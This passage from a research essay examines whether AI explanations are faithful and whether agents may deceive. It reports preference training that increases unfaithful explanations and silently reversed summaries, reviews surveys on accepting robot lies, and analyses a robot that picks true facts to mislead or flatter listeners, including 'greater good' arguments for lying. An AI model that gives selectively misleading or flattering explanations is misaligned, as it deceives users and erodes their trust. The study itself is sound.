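The researchers first had the reward model pick the best of 16 responses. Accuracy in maths rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The advantage from having the solution shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 percentage points, so the rise in accuracy does not by itself show more cheating. The pronoun task gave clearer evidence. Stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the gap between answers with and without the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points,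 but admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. In both tasks, the share of unfaithful explanations increased with the number of responses the reward model could choose from.

They then trained the language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. The table shows the percentage of explanations that were unfaithful, meaning that the answer depended on the forbidden information but the explanation didn't mention it.

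| Training | Maths, one response | Maths, majority of 16 | Pronouns, one response | Pronouns, majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| DPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| DPO with a 27-billion-parameter reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |

Unfaithful explanations became more common in six of the eight comparisons and less common in two, both on the pronoun task with the smaller reward model. The effect therefore depends on which explanations a particular reward model scores highly. The language model already gave many unfaithful explanations before this extra training, so the training mostly made an existing fault worse. Because the researchers designed both tasks so that honesty and reward would conflict, the percentages don't measure how often unfaithful explanations occur in ordinary use.

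Newer and larger experiments also find that preference training can reduce faithfulness, though of a different kind: faithfulness to a source document. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of documents that were identical except for their central claim. One version agreed with what the model was likely to believe and the other contradicted it. The models summarised each document, and the researchers measured how much less often the summaries reported the contradictory claim faithfully than the agreeing one.

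For Tülu 3, an openly published model with 70 billion parameters, this gap was 4.2 percentage points after training on example responses and 31.2 after DPO. On documents about safety and social bias, the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, and the share that silently reversed the document's claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the preference data had marked faithful summaries of objectionable documents as bad responses. That may be part of the reason, but DPO still added 11.5 points to the gap in a separate training run without safety data.

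This experiment shows that training a model to give responses people approve of can change what it reports, without any warning to the reader. A reader who trusts an inaccurate summary of a document would form a false belief about its contents, which is closer to lost understanding than to misplaced trust in a decision. The experiment can't show that preference training makes a model's explanations of its decisions less faithful, because the model misreported a document rather than its own reasons.

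*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Explanations from every model it tested helped other models predict what the explaining model would do in related cases. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is one of the few tests of understanding as the ability to predict an agent's behaviour, although the predictors were models, not people. The results contrast with *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which gives a reason to doubt that language models can explain themselves faithfully at all. They generate explanations by the same process as answers and have no separate access to that process.

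Training can also make explanations more faithful if it rewards faithfulness. Cheah, Siegel and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded two small language models for disclosing the factors that had affected their decisions. The models' scores on a faithfulness measure rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on tasks outside the training data. Such a score is itself a proxy for faithfulness, and a model may learn to raise it in unhelpful ways. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) examined individual cases in which faithfulness scores had improved after DPO. In one, the reasoning became more consistent with the model's answer, but the answer was still wrong. In others, little changed except the wording.

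## What people say they would accept

A designer might defend giving a less valid explanation by saying that people don't mind. Chakraborti and Kambhampati raised the question of preferred explanations and, in the same year, published *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, which reports a survey about misleading a teammate for the good of the team.

### A survey about a rescue team

The researchers recruited 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to imagine two teammates searching an earthquake-damaged building for victims. Of these, 49 imagined having a human teammate, 48 imagined having a robot teammate, and 50 judged how a robot treated its human teammate. Everyone rated seven statements on a five-point scale.

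The scenario about explanations is a variant of the swimming pool example. A true explanation of the detour has to mention several piles of rubble, but a single false claim, that a door is blocked, would also satisfy the teammate. Participants rated whether it was fine to make this claim "since it achieves the purpose of the explanation more effectively", and then whether it was still fine if a replay of the team's actions would probably reveal the lie.

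Another question was about the explanation that the left and right blocks are not connected in the upper part of the map. This is true, but the planner had not used it.

The other four questions covered two ways of steering a teammate. In one, someone falsely reports that an area is clear so that the teammate will search elsewhere. In the other, someone without a key blocks the teammate's path, forcing the teammate to take a longer route and unlock a door for both of them.

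| Behaviour | First answer | If the teammate will probably find out |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely reporting that an area is clear | split between agreement and disagreement in all three groups | much the same |
| Falsely saying that a door is blocked, to explain a plan | mostly positive; about 60% positive when a robot was told | positive only when a robot was told |
| Giving a true reason that the planner did not use | with a human teammate, more than half positive and 15% opposed; about 10 points more support when a robot gave the reason and 20 when a robot received it | not asked |
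| Blocking the teammate's path | ambivalent with a human teammate; more support when a robot did it; 60% positive when someone did it to a robot | less support, but still most when the teammate was a robot |

Across the scenarios, answers were divided for and against misleading a teammate. Yet *When is it OK for AI to lie?*, an ASU News article from the researchers' university, reported that public perception "is positive toward AI lying for the greater good".

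That summary also leaves out who was lying to whom. The figure of about 60% for the false explanation comes from people who imagined lying to a robot. Only the second group considered a robot lying to a person, which is the relevant case for an agent that explains itself to people. Overall, the answers were almost identical whether a robot or a human was misleading a human teammate, although Chakraborti and Kambhampati had thought that a robot's lies might seem less troubling because a robot need not feel bad about them. Nobody in the survey was asked to imagine being the person misled.

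The support for the unused reason suggests that people care less about faithfulness than about truth. However, the unused reason was closely related to the real one. If rubble closes every passage between the two blocks, the blocks are not connected, so the explanation summarises facts that the planner did use. People might be less tolerant of a robot that followed a preset route and then cited the rubble.

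### Weaknesses of the survey

The statements said that the lie would work. Sreedharan and colleagues include this condition when they cite the survey, writing that lay users seem open to such deception "when it is guaranteed to lead to higher team utility". In a real building, a robot can't be sure the lie will work, and a false report that an area is clear could leave a victim undiscovered, a risk the scenario doesn't mention. Both statements about blocking a teammate's path refer to "untrue information", although nobody says anything in that scenario, so it is unclear what participants were agreeing to.

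If 60% of a group of only 48 people approve of something, the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 73%, even if the group is a random sample of the public. Two groups of this size would have to differ by about 20 points on a question for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so the 10-point difference for the unused reason is weak evidence. Chakraborti and Kambhampati write that some answers did not vary significantly between groups, but they report no statistical test. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, the 2018 version of the paper, called support for blocking a robot's path "significantly positive", but the published version calls it "relatively more positive". The 2018 version also limited its conclusion to "the abstract level of the thought experiment" and suggested that higher stakes, such as lives saved, might change people's answers.

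The survey is only indirect evidence about preferred explanations. None of its seven questions asked about choosing one true explanation over another because the listener would prefer it. A direct question could have described the two pairs of rubble locations from the pool example and asked whether the robot may give Dave the pair he would rather hear, even though the other pair is more stable.

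### Does it matter that the deceiver is a machine?

Later experiments support the finding that people judge a deceptive machine much as they judge a deceptive person. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, analysed answers from 333 people about a hotel receptionist called Ken, who was described to some as an experienced employee and to others as an advanced robot. A guest asks for the manager, and Ken says she isn't in the hotel, although he thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed. When she really was in her office, 92% of participants said Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. They also blamed the two equally.

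In another version of the story, the manager had gone out without Ken knowing, so his statement was accidentally true. Most people still said that Ken had lied, with 75% saying so when he was a human and 64% when he was a robot, a difference that was not statistically significant. This doesn't settle how people would judge an agent that selects true facts, since such an agent believes what it says, but it suggests that they would consider the agent's aim as well as the accuracy of its statements.

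The lie told by Kneer's receptionist did not benefit the guest. In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) studied deception that serves an employer or client. They asked 424 people in the United States to rate five stories about a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer and two spokespeople, each either a human or an AI system. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated deception by AI 0.02 points more permissible than deception by humans, with a margin of error of about 0.35 points.

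In this study, unlike the 2019 survey, some participants imagined being deceived themselves. They rated the deception 0.27 points less permissible than people who read about strangers deceiving strangers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sarkadi and colleagues recruited 810 people and excluded nearly half for failing attention checks or not finishing. People who described themselves as more religious or better off were more permissive.

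Participants assigned about half a point less responsibility to whoever benefited from the deception when the deceiver was an AI system. A company could therefore face less blame for a misleading explanation when it comes from the company's software, even if people find the deception itself just as wrong.

### Lying, hiding and selecting

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) compared different kinds of deception by having each of 498 participants read one of three stories. In the first, a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease asks when her husband will be home. He died three years ago, but a care robot tells her he will be home soon. In the second, a cleaning robot in a rented holiday home secretly films a guest. In the third, a robot that has no feelings complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore, and a colleague asks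 another worker to take its place.

| Story | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Share who called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| Secret filming | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |
| Pretended soreness | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |

People found the lie and the pretended soreness about equally deceptive, but their approval differed by 62 points, so it must have depended on something besides perceived deception. When asked how they would justify the lie, 98 people mentioned preventing harm or sparing the woman's feelings. The pretended soreness had no such benefit, and it left another worker with a heavy couch to carry. Opinions about the lie varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points, so many people disapproved of it even though the average was positive.

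Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, so these results don't show that people find hiding worse than lying. Secret filming is an invasion of privacy, which people might condemn just as strongly if the robot had lied about the camera. Secret filming is also very different from leaving a pile of rubble out of an explanation. Rosero and colleagues' definition of the first kind of deception includes omitting details about the world, but their story for it contains only an outright lie.

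Research on negotiation treats lying and withholding information as separate tactics. USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020) describes a study of which tactics people would endorse for a program that negotiates on their behalf. Participants were more willing to endorse being nice or tough than lying, withholding information or using negative emotion to manipulate the other side. This is some evidence that people have reservations about omission too. But a negotiator usually withholds information from an opponent, whereas an agent that gives a short explanation often does so to save its own user time.

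In one of Sarkadi and colleagues' stories, a marketing system misleads people by selecting true facts, never giving false information. It exploits the fact that many people think a quarter is more than a third to make its offer look better than a competitor's. The researchers leave a breakdown of the results by story to future work, so we can't tell from their figures whether people judged this system more leniently than one that lies. *Deception detection in educational AI* investigates whether Japanese school pupils notice four techniques that a robot can use to deceive, but not whether people approve of them. None of these studies separately examines an agent that picks the true explanation a person would like best.

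People who accept a false explanation might still object to a true one chosen to please. The lies people approved of had a stated benefit, either for the team or for the person deceived. A true explanation chosen because it makes a lender look good has no comparable benefit for the applicant. If people judge mainly by purpose, as the justifications in Rosero and colleagues' study suggest, they could approve of the care robot's lie and object to the lender's true explanation.

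### From acceptance to permissibility

Surveys of acceptance are most useful for predicting how people will react, but people's answers may change after a little experience. In the negotiation research, according to the British Psychological Society, a short encounter with a tough bot made people more willing to endorse deceptive tactics and an encounter with a fair one made them less willing, although neither bot had deceived anyone.

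People can also enjoy a deception and trust the deceiver less because of it. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) compared a robot that hands something over directly with one that playfully tricks the person first. People found the trick more pleasant and engaging, but they rated the robot that tricked them as less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent, and felt less safe with it. The type of handover accounted for roughly half of the variation in ratings of pleasure and perceived safety (η² = 0.45 and 0.50, respectively). A designer who asked only whether people liked the robot would have missed the loss of trust. The trick was physical and harmless, though, so the result may not carry over to explanations.

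A designer can't safely rely on a language model to say what people would accept. Rogers et al. (2024) found that most models' answers about whether a robot should lie resembled people's in a high-risk scenario but generally differed in low-risk ones. Most everyday explanations are low-risk. Newer models may match people's answers more closely.

Even a perfect prediction of what people would accept would not settle whether a less valid explanation is permissible. People in these studies often approve because they believe a factual claim, such as that the lie helps the team, which could be false even if most people believe it. The people who approve may also not be the people affected. If half the public would accept a false explanation, the robot can't infer from that average whether Dave would.

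Attitudes can also change. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that support for doctors deceiving patients has fallen considerably. If acceptance were enough to make deception permissible, the same lie to the same kind of patient would have been permissible once and wrong later. Someone who thinks social norms determine which deception is wrong could accept this conclusion. Anyone else needs a reason beyond acceptance to judge the lie, such as that it harms the patient or that the patient agreed to it.

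Widespread rejection has the same limitation, since people may object to a harmless practice just for being unfamiliar. But rejection after discovery deserves more weight than approval beforehand, because by then people know what the agent did. In the 2019 survey, support for the false explanation disappeared once the human teammate was likely to find out. Participants may have feared an awkward conversation, or realised they could not justify the lie to the person they had told it to. We can't tell from the survey which reason they had, and only the second suggests that the lie was wrong.

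## Whether a selection of true facts can deceive

An agent can make only true statements and still pick them to suit the listener. Philosophers disagree about whether a person who does this is deceiving the listener, manipulating them or doing neither. The disagreement is easiest to see when a speaker says the same words to different listeners.

### One explanation, three listeners

In the building with three shorter routes (without the locked door), suppose Ines, Tom and Ruth each have the same faulty map and ask the robot why it took the long way round. It gives them all the same answer: the floor on the north route is wet (n1), and there is an obstacle on each of the other two routes (m2 and s1). It doesn't mention the new wall on the north route (n2). The answer is true, complete and stable for all three, but the robot has a different reason each time for choosing the wet floor over the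 wall:

- Ines knows the corridor with the wet floor, so she can picture the problem at once. She is leaving the building tonight for good.
- Tom would need longer to take in the news about the wall. He plans to use the north route tomorrow, when the floor will be dry.
- Ruth warned last month that a pipe above the north corridor would burst. The wet floor proves her right, which she enjoys hearing. She has no further use for the map.

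### Causing a false belief and letting one continue

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan gave an unusually broad account of deception in *The Intent to Deceive* (1977). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains, they held that a person can deceive by causing someone to gain or keep a false belief, or to lose or fail to gain a true one (commission), or by allowing any of these to happen (omission). This gives eight forms of deception, including letting a child go on believing in Santa Claus.

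By this standard the robot deceives all three listeners by omission, because their maps show an open passage where the wall stands and the robot doesn't correct the error. Some philosophers object to part of Chisholm and Feehan's list, because stopping someone from learning a truth leaves that person ignorant but doesn't deceive them. That objection would apply if the maps were blank at that spot, but these listeners have a false belief about what is there.

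The concept of deception by omission is too broad because it covers nearly every explanation. Any explanation that leaves a false belief in place qualifies, including both published explanations of the Fetch robot's plan. An agent can even deceive this way without speaking. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) describes an agent that chooses, from among its optimal plans, the one closest to what the person expects, and calls this a lie by omission because it maintains the person's incorrect beliefs. If that is deception, so is the robot's answer to Ines, yet she seems to have no grounds for complaint.

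Deception by commission is narrower. Chisholm and Feehan count someone as causing a false belief to continue if the other person would have given it up "but for the act". Suppose Tom was about to look at the north corridor, where he would have seen the wall, but stayed where he was because the robot's answer satisfied him. The robot then caused him to keep his mistake. If he was never going to look, the robot only allowed him to keep it. Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, defined both forms in logic and concluded that reasoning about deception is nonmonotonic, meaning that further information can overturn a conclusion. Here, learning that Tom had no intention of looking would overturn the conclusion that the robot caused him to keep his mistake.

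Chisholm and Feehan's classification leaves open which of these forms are wrong, but they thought lying was worse than the rest. Lee (2010) sets out their argument in *Why Lying is Worse Than Trickery*. Anyone who asserts something gives the listener a right to expect that the speaker believes it, and a liar violates this right. Someone who deceives in another way has given no such right, so only lying is "essentially a breach of faith". The robot believes everything it tells Tom, in the sense that its model contains each fact, so on this argument it does not breach faith with him, even though he will find a wall in his way tomorrow.

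### What a listener infers from silence

Tom may also have gained a new false belief. Before he asked, he thought the north route was clear. Now he thinks a wet floor is its only problem and that the route will be clear once the floor dries, although the robot never said so.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people draw such conclusions. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating with them, and so is trying to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give the right amount of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives his two rules about amount, which are to be as informative as the exchange requires and no more. It also quotes his example of a driver who is low on gas and hears that there is a station around the corner. The driver will infer that the station is probably open, because the remark would otherwise be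 useless. Grice called a message conveyed this way an implicature.

*Grice's System* sets out the general pattern by which a listener works out an implicature. Tom's version might go like this:

1. The robot told me that the floor is wet.
2. I have no reason to think it is holding back information I need.
3. If it knew of an obstacle that would still be there tomorrow, it would have told me.
4. It can expect me to reason this way, and it has done nothing to stop me.
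5. So it means me to think that the route will be open once the floor dries.

The third step is sound only if the exchange requires information about tomorrow. The robot follows something like Grice's two rules, since the completeness test makes it say enough and the search for a low total weight discourages it from saying more. But it applies them only to the question of whether today's route was the best, and one obstacle per route is enough to answer that. If Tom asked only about today and the robot knew nothing of his plans, he has read too much into the answer. The same true sentence would convey something false if the robot knew about his plans, or if he had asked what was wrong with the north route.

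Ines needed nothing more, but Ruth may wrongly conclude that the burst pipe forced the robot to take the detour, and that the north route would have stayed open if someone had listened to her. The wall would have closed it anyway. People generally expect an explanation to give the fact that made the difference. Mentioning only the wet floor suggests that it made the difference, but neither blockage did, since either was enough without the other.

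A speaker can cancel an implicature by contradicting it. If the robot adds that there are other obstacles on the north route, neither Tom nor Ruth can reasonably draw the false conclusion. They still don't know about the wall, but they have a reason to ask. The implicature also disappears if they know that the robot never mentions more than one obstacle per route, because they then can't infer from its silence that there are no others.

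### Whether misleading is better than lying

Suppose the robot had mentioned only the wet floor to make Tom think the north route would be open tomorrow. The philosopher Jennifer Saul would call that deliberately misleading. *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (Saul, 2021) defines a lie as a statement the speaker knows is false and makes in order to deceive. A deliberately misleading statement is true, but the speaker intends to use its truth to give the audience a false belief. For example, someone who knows little about statistics lies by claiming to be an expert, but misleads by mentioning a real appearance on a United Nations statistics panel in order to seem like one.

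Many people think misleading someone is less wrong than lying to them. In a standard example, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he has since been killed. "He's fine" would be a lie, whereas "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would be true but misleading. Many people think the second answer is better.

Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that this preference is a mistake. She holds that, all else being equal, misleading is no better than lying except in a few very special contexts. Webber (2023) summarises her reasons. Lying and misleading need not differ in the speaker's intention or the effect on the listener, and they hardly differ in means, since both use the ordinary rules of conversation to produce a false belief. On this view, a robot that set out to deceive Tom using only true statements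 would be acting no better than if it had told him that there was no wall.

Clea Rees disagrees with Saul and argues that misleading is generally worse than lying, because a listener has to trust both what a speaker asserts and what the speaker implies, and a misleader exploits both kinds of trust while a liar exploits only one. Webber also disagrees with Saul, but he thinks that lying is generally worse. Chisholm and Feehan's point about breach of faith supports his view.

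Saul's argument seems right about blame when the aim and the result are the same. But "everything else held fixed" is a hard condition to meet for an agent that edits a person's map. Tom can rely on every correction the robot gave him, whereas a denial would have added an error to his map. So even someone who accepts that the two robots deserve equal blame has a reason to rank denial among the more serious departures from validity.

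Saul's definition also requires an intention to produce a false belief. In the three cases as first described, the robot had no such intention. It wanted to save Ines and Tom some effort and to please Ruth, and any false belief was a side effect. The encyclopedia's entry on lying lists Saul among the many philosophers who hold that nobody can deceive by accident, and Chisholm and Feehan among those who think it possible. So Chisholm and Feehan would say that the robot deceived Tom, but Saul would not.

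### Manipulation without falsehood

In Ruth's case, the robot's reason for picking that fact seems more wrong than her false belief. Accounts of manipulation are better suited to explaining this, because most of them don't require anyone to say anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that purely factual information might manipulate people through what it includes. Nutrition labels, for instance, may lead shoppers to choose food for health instead of taste.

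In his 1996 paper *Manipulative Actions*, Robert Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if too much of it goes to something less relevant to the choice.

The encyclopedia lists several rivals to this definition. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. Robert Goodin asks whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the person's presumed will. Michael Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who influences another person without caring whether the influence reveals reasons to them. The table applies each account to the three listeners.

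| Account | Ines | Tom | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle | not manipulation | manipulation only if the robot is trying to keep his attention off the wall | manipulation if the robot is trying to make her prouder than her warning deserves |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | manipulation, unless she can easily find out how the robot chooses | the same | the same |
| Goodin | not manipulation | manipulation if the robot's answer implies that the route will be open | depends on whether she would want to be flattered |
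| Klenk | not manipulation | manipulation if the robot gave no thought to what he needs to know | manipulation |

The hidden-influence account is too strict in Ines's case. She doesn't know that the robot prefers to mention places familiar to her, but teachers often choose familiar examples without saying so. Klenk's account handles the case better, because the robot picks the fact she can picture most easily to make its reasons clear to her.

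Even when the robot flatters Ruth, it shows some concern for reasons, since it only considers explanations that justify its route, and the wet floor is a good reason. This is a problem for another account in the encyclopedia, by Claudia Mills, who writes that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. But Mills adds that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", which does fit the robot, because it chose among good reasons by their effect on Ruth's mood.

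A single flattering explanation matters little, but the robot will explain itself to Ruth many times. Suppose she gives 20 warnings over a year and ten of them are right. The robot mentions in its explanation whenever she was right, and when she was wrong it chooses an equally good explanation that leaves this out. Ruth hears about ten successes and no failures. Each explanation is true and complete, so checking them one at a time would reveal no fault. Together they give her a badly biased sample of her own record, and she may start to trust her judgement more than she should. If she does, her belief falls short by Noggle's standard, but the robot has manipulated her only if it was trying to bring this about.

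### The defence that every explanation selects

The strongest defense of the robot is that every explanation leaves something out, so the robot may as well keep the facts that suit the listener. When Dave demanded the whole truth about the damaged building, he got hours of detail about rubble.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin strengthens this defence in *True Enough* (2017), where she argues that understanding often relies on what she calls "felicitous falsehoods". Physicists explain how real gases behave by describing an ideal gas, whose molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. No such gas exists, but the description brings out a relation between pressure, volume and temperature that many real gases roughly follow. Someone who described every molecule accurately instead would understand less.

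The robot could also tell Tom a felicitous falsehood, that the north corridor is closed. This isn't strictly true, because he could walk along it as far as the wall, but it would help him more tomorrow than the accurate report of a wet floor. The rules of model reconciliation allow the robot to give him the accurate report but not the useful simplification. So something besides strict truth must separate a good selection from a bad one.

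Elgin's argument justifies simplifications that help someone understand. That covers the robot's choice for Ines, who grasped the point faster, but not its choice for Ruth, because being proved right didn't help her understand anything better. The fact that selection is unavoidable is a weak defense on its own. Defenders of nudges, which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, use the same defense for doctors, who have to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation counters this defense with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, the robot has to leave something out, but that doesn't entitle it to choose what to leave out for just any purpose.

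One way to restrict the purpose is to count a selection as innocent only if the person could learn what the agent left out and would not object to having missed it. This test combines Susser and colleagues' worry about influences that people can't easily notice with Goodin's question about what people would want.

Ines's case passes the test easily, because she can ask for the full list and has no reason to mind that she didn't get it. Tom will object as soon as he reaches the wall. The robot might reply that it would have answered any question he asked, but he had no reason to ask one, because its answer had seemed to settle the matter. The test protects Tom only if "could learn" means that he had some sign that there was more to learn.

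Ruth loses nothing practical, so it is less obvious why she would object. Fehige and Wessels offer a reason in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*. People can want to avoid false beliefs for its own sake, not only because false beliefs lead to trouble. If getting what we want is part of faring well, giving such a person a false belief harms them directly. If Ruth has this desire about her own judgement, the robot has harmed her even if she never acts on the mistake. If she would honestly prefer the flattery, she wouldn't object, and the test gives no ground for condemning the robot.

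Some people will find that too lenient, and the test has other weaknesses. It counts only the listener's objections. A colleague of Ruth's who had warned everyone about the wall gets no credit in the explanation Ruth receives, and might object even if she doesn't. With hindsight, people may also object to omissions that nobody could have known would matter, so it is fairer to judge the agent by what it could have known when it spoke. The agent also has to predict the objection, because someone who doesn't know about an omission can't complain about it.

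Guenin (2005) defends a stricter rule for scholarship, a duty not to deceive that has no exceptions and covers assertions, implicatures and omissions that affect what people believe. This makes sense for a scientific paper, whose readers will use it for purposes its writer can't anticipate. But the same rule could require a robot answering a passing question to give nearly the full list of differences, since almost every omission leaves some false belief uncorrected.

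### What could stand in for an intention

Noggle's definition requires an attempt and Saul's requires an intention. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, likewise describes deception as intentionally causing false beliefs. It is unclear how these definitions apply to a program that adds up weights and returns the lowest total. If a program has no intentions, it can't deceive or manipulate anyone under these definitions, even if its listeners end up with false beliefs.

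Two works on AI replace intention with something an outsider can observe. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a lie as a false statement "strategically selected and optimised for the speaker's benefit", with little or no effort to make it truthful. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) calls deception strategic when an agent's tendency to deceive is sensitive to particular rewards, incentives or instructions. The paper's definition of deception requires only that the agent induce false beliefs, so it can apply to true statements.

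If an agent chooses its explanation by minimising a weighted sum, one can change what a weight responds to and see whether the explanation changes. Suppose two robots both give the wet floor a weight of 1 and the wall a weight of 3, so both tell Tom about the floor. In the first robot, both weights measure only the effort of understanding. In the second, the floor's weight also measures only effort, but the wall's weight is 0.5 for effort and 2.5 for how unwelcome the news would be. If the designer removes the part about unwelcome news, the first robot still mentions the floor, but the second switches to the wall. This shows that the second robot, unlike the first, left out the wall because Tom wouldn't have liked hearing about it.

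Still, neither robot is aiming to give Tom a false belief, because its weights give no credit for his being wrong. Weights learned from people's approval could come closer to that aim. If people give higher ratings to explanations that leave their mistakes uncorrected, the learning process will favour those explanations, although nobody asked for that.

The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation discusses a similar program, which tests versions of a website and keeps those that get people to do more of what the site's owner wants. One could say that such a program manipulates people only in a looser sense, or that manipulation doesn't require intention. Klenk's account is a middle position, because a program can lack any concern for people's reasons without intending anything.

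Another option is to blame the designer, who does have intentions. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need not intend to mislead anyone, only to want a certain response and be reckless about how they get it. A designer who sets the weights by approval and never checks what people believe after hearing the explanations would fit that description. Tom would then have a complaint against the designer, even if a robot cannot wrong him.

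## Whether benefit or consent can justify a less valid explanation

A designer can admit that an explanation is deceptive and still argue that the deception does more good than harm. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this the "greater good" argument. Communication is often limited in a rescue, and a robot that spends less time explaining its route can spend more time searching. In the swimming pool example, the false claim that there is no door takes one correction, while the honest explanation takes two.

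The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell go further in their 2017 book chapter *White Lies on Silver Tongues*, arguing that robots will need to deceive if they are to work closely with people. They gave several examples in an interview with Gizmodo when the book came out. If a murderer asks where his intended victim is, a robot that can lie could send him the wrong way instead of just staying silent. People build goodwill by complimenting a colleague's haircut whether or not they like it. An engineer may triple a time estimate, as Scotty does in *Star Trek*, so that an unforeseen delay doesn't upset the supervisor's plans.

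These examples show that some lies are useful, but they don't closely resemble an explanation. The robot doesn't work for the murderer, and nobody wants him to have accurate information. A compliment on a haircut rarely affects what the colleague does next. The tripled estimate is closer, because the supervisor plans around it, but the engineer could honestly give the same protection by saying that the job should take a day and might take three. The pool robot could also give a short, honest answer by saying that rubble blocks the direct routes and it can send the details later. The benefit of a lie is only what it adds to the best honest alternative, and in this case that may be a few seconds saved.

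A lie can be more welcome than the truth. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, report that a lie may protect a relationship when the truth would cause needless hurt, as with a disappointing present. They also report that honest feedback at work strengthens relationships and helps the recipient grow, especially when the speaker makes it easy to take in. The real reason for a loan rejection may well hurt the applicant, but they need it to decide what to do next.

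Isaac and Bridewell separate tact from deception by the speaker's motives. The norms of conversation can conflict with one another and with politeness, and someone who praises a friend's bad singing puts politeness ahead of strict truth. In *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac (2018) hold that a speaker deceives when an "ulterior motive", a goal outside these norms, outranks them, as when a salesman cares more about selling a car than about being truthful. By this standard, a robot that gives Dave the shorter of two true explanations is following an ordinary norm, while a lender that gives whichever reason makes it look best has an ulterior motive. The standard helps less with the missing door, because if brevity can outrank truthfulness without limit, the robot that denies the door would wrongly count as merely being brief.

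### Knowing what a lie will lead to

Anyone who lies for the greater good has to predict the consequences, and Chakraborti and Kambhampati say the argument's critics mainly doubt that this can be done. Suppose the lie about the door saves ten seconds, but Dave might later send a medic on a twenty-minute detour because he still thinks there is no door, even though someone has cleared the rubble. If the chance of this is more than 1 in 120, the lie wastes more time on average than it saves. The robot can't easily estimate that chance, because it depends on what Dave will do with his map.

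The lie also makes the robot's errors harder to catch. If Dave has heard over the radio that another team has cleared the rubble, he won't think to tell the robot, because it gave a missing door as its reason.

Bridewell argues in the interview that nobody has to believe what they hear, since listeners can weigh the source, the context and the content. But they need evidence to do that. He and Isaac also argue that the truth of a statement isn't enough to reveal deception, and that a listener must infer the speaker's motive from other evidence. Dave can't see the door from outside, and he may know nothing about how the robot ranks its explanations.

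### The cost of discovery

People usually deal with the same agent many times, so one discovered lie can affect how they treat everything else it tells them. Suppose each less valid explanation gains the team 1 unit, in time saved or annoyance avoided, and carries a 5% chance that the person will find out. Over 20 uses, the chance of at least one discovery is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If the gains continue after discovery, they total 20 units. The practice is then worthwhile only if the harm from lost trust is less than 20 / 0.64, or about 31 units.

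Several assumptions in this calculation favour the practice, including that a person who finds out about it will keep accepting such explanations and keep believing the honest ones. The table shows the results without these assumptions.

| After the person finds out | The practice pays over 20 uses if | The practice pays over 100 uses if |
|---|---|---|
| The gains continue, and the loss of trust has a fixed cost | the cost is below 31 units | the cost is below 101 units |
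| The gains stop, and the loss of trust has a fixed cost | the cost is below 20 units | the cost is below 20 units |
| The person ignores every later explanation, honest or not | an honest explanation is worth less than 1.8 units | an honest explanation is worth less than 0.25 units |

In the last row, each explanation the person believes is worth v units if it is honest and v + 1 if it isn't. On average, the person believes 12.8 of the 20 explanations, including the one that exposes the agent, so the practice yields more than honesty if 12.8 × (v + 1) is greater than 20v.

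If deception causes a single fixed loss but its gains continue, a long relationship looks like a good reason to deceive, because the gains accumulate. If the person stops listening altogether, a long relationship is a reason to be honest, because the agent has more to lose. Most people probably react somewhere between these extremes.

The calculation also ignores any harm that a false belief does before anyone notices it, and it treats each person as isolated. If ten people use robots of the same design and share what they find, together they will reach 20 uses after two explanations each. However, some assumptions may be too harsh. With a 1% chance of discovery, the limit rises from 31 units to 110. Some people will also forgive a lie that helped them.
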